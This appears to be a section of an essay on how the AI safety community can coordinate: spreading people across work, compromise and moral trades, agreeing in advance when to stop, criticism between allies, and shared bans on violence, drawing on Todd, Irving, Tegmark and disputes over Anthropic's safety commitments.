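The portfolio approach that Benjamin Todd recommends for 80,000 Hours has three steps: list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out how people should ideally be spread across them, and help move the community towards that spread. This can lead someone to take a job other than the one where she would do the most good. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good at a company or 8 in a campaign, and Ben would do 9 at the company or 3 in the campaign. Ana would do more good than Ben at the company, but if each post needs one of them, sending her to the campaign and Ben to the company produces 17 units, while the reverse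 produces 13.

The approach can correct lopsided mixes and fill gaps. Nobody has to sign an agreement, but people need to know what others are doing and be willing to switch to other work. EA Forum's *Altruistic coordination* warns that the necessary communication and trust can take a lot of effort to maintain. 80,000 Hours has promoted the approach for years, and its job board, which opened in 2017, makes some gaps easier to see. Todd suggests a rough division of effective altruists between problems, with 40% on the most effective one and 15% spread over neglected ones that might later become the most important. He warns that these figures could easily change by ten percentage points or more.

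The approach is less useful for strategies that might do more harm than good, such as pause campaigns, because people who disagree about these strategies will disagree at the first step. It can help them decide how many people should campaign only after they have agreed that some should.

### Compromise and trade

Todd's rule of compromise applies when people can't agree. If you can do a lot of good by other people's standards at little cost by your own, do it, and don't cause them serious harm for a small benefit. His figures are:

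| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Value by your own assessment | 10 | 11 |
| Value by other people's assessment | 30 | 10 |

Judging only by your own assessment, you would choose B, because A is 1 unit worse for you. But A is 20 units better for the others. For example, a protest group might slightly prefer to denounce a company's safety team by name, while the team's allies think this would ruin years of work. In that case, the group should leave the names out. Todd adds that the others' strong preference is also evidence that A is better than you think.

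One group can follow this rule without anybody's permission, though doing so is easier if others follow it too. The rule reduces the effort that allies waste on opposing each other, but only where one side cares much more than the other. Nobody seems to have measured how often people in the field follow it. The rule doesn't resolve the two donors' dilemma, because each donor values their own favourite at 4 units and security research at only 1.

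A bargain like a moral trade could resolve it. In a moral trade, people with different moral views each give up something that matters less to them than to the other. The two donors differ in their beliefs rather than their moral views, but each can still agree to fund security research on condition that the other does too. Each then estimates the total at 2 instead of 0.

Both donors have to accept the deal and be able to check that the other keeps it, because each would still gain by cheating. They could pay into a joint account that releases the money only for security research. Or, if they make grants every year, they could punish cheating by withholding cooperation the next year. This resembles "tit for tat", a computer program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. It scored highest in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournaments, in which programs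 played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The threat of punishment gives less protection if the donors expect AI to transform the world within two years, because a donor who cheats then has little future cooperation to lose.

People made such trades in the 2000 American presidential election, when some supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states voted for Al Gore in exchange for Gore supporters in safe states voting for Nader. A deal between a funder of lab engagement and a funder of pause campaigns would be harder to keep, because a third donor could pay for whatever the first two stopped funding.

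A conditional promise can also help people who agree but are afraid to act alone. Tegmark says that someone at a leading company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for his career. Tegmark invited such people to tell him privately that they would sign if a chosen number of colleagues did. If six employees each set that number at five, all six can sign together. They need to trust only the person who keeps the list.

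### Separating groups in public

Groups can protect themselves from one another's scandals by having different names, staff and funders, and by saying openly where they disagree. Any group can do this on its own. The November 2026 statement that called Anthropic unsafe very publicly distanced other parts of the field from the company. It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

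The line did not persuade hostile commentators. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, describes two factions, one loyal to Anthropic and the other trying to stop AI development. It accuses both of wanting an enlightened few to take power from ordinary people. Separation is more likely to work on people who haven't made up their minds, and the Austrian experiment on climate protest gives some reason to expect it would.

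But groups that keep apart may stop sharing information, and the public criticism that protects them from a scandal can also deepen the division between camps. It makes sense for groups to keep their names, money and responsibility separate while continuing to talk to each other.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before starting on a strategy, a group can agree on conditions that would make it stop. Such an agreement can protect the field from people who have become too attached to the strategy to judge it, and it makes a trial easier for opponents to tolerate. A funder and the people it pays can adopt these conditions without consulting anyone else.

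Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a stopping condition for a pause itself. A leading company would stop trying to make its models more capable, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if other companies didn't pause in response. This answers much of Alexander's worry, because the company would keep its researchers and could start competing again. But Irving thinks it may be no easier to get a company to promise a conditional pause than a simple one. Its managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals were responding, which companies rarely do.

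People who can rewrite the conditions that bind them may do so, as Anthropic did. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had by then changed the promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the system in 2024 and did state which abilities would require the fourth level. But its policy lacked the detailed warning tests originally promised. The company later dropped its promise to pause as well.

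The decision to stop should therefore be made by someone who would lose little if the work ended. A funder can refuse to renew a grant, and an employee can tell a friend outside the company, in writing, what would make her resign. The friend can't force her to leave, but can remind her of what she wrote before she had shares and a team.

### Criticism between allies

Open criticism can expose overconfidence and conflicts of interest, and it needs no prior agreement. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He pointed to its enormous spending on computing power, its abandoned pledge to pause and a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. Dario Amodei replied at length, listing costly decisions that he thought showed the company's good faith, including a delayed model release and support for limits on chip exports.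 Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* praises the reply without accepting all of it. The exchange didn't settle the dispute, but it gave both sides specific claims to check.

The argument over Alexander's post also made the disagreement more precise. Within three days of the post, Irving had distinguished a permanent pause from one that ends if nobody follows, so people who had disagreed about "stopping alone" could then say which they meant.

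Critics need some protection from punishment. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October feared that their former colleagues would now stay silent. Criticism can also be unfair. 80,000 Hours notes that a rumour can seem to come from several people when they all heard it from the same person. It suggests asking for the reasons behind a bad opinion of someone, and letting people respond before publishing criticism of them.

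### Limits for everyone

Some acts are so harmful that no group should count them as part of its strategy. Violence, threats and fraud are the clearest cases. A shared ban on such acts reduces the risk of a scandal that damages everyone, and newcomers learn from it what their allies will not excuse.

Such a ban would work only if almost every group accepted it and those with money, jobs or conference places enforced it. PauseAI banned the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. Effective altruism has staff who collect complaints and can exclude people from events. For minor offences, 80,000 Hours suggests doubling the penalty each time, so that a person might lose the community's help for one month, then two, then four. It thinks some offences deserve permanent exclusion the first time. No comparable body covers the whole AI safety field, so someone expelled from one group can join another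 or start their own.

The list of forbidden acts has to be short. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, and a person who agrees may refuse to work on it or fund it. But the field can't make that a rule for everyone while many of its members work at AI companies and believe they are making those companies safer. Banning work with AI labs would split the field into the two camps that Tegmark described. Members can agree to ban violence even if they disagree about companies or pauses, and funders can enforce that ban by refusing money to any group that plans, threatens or excuses an attack.
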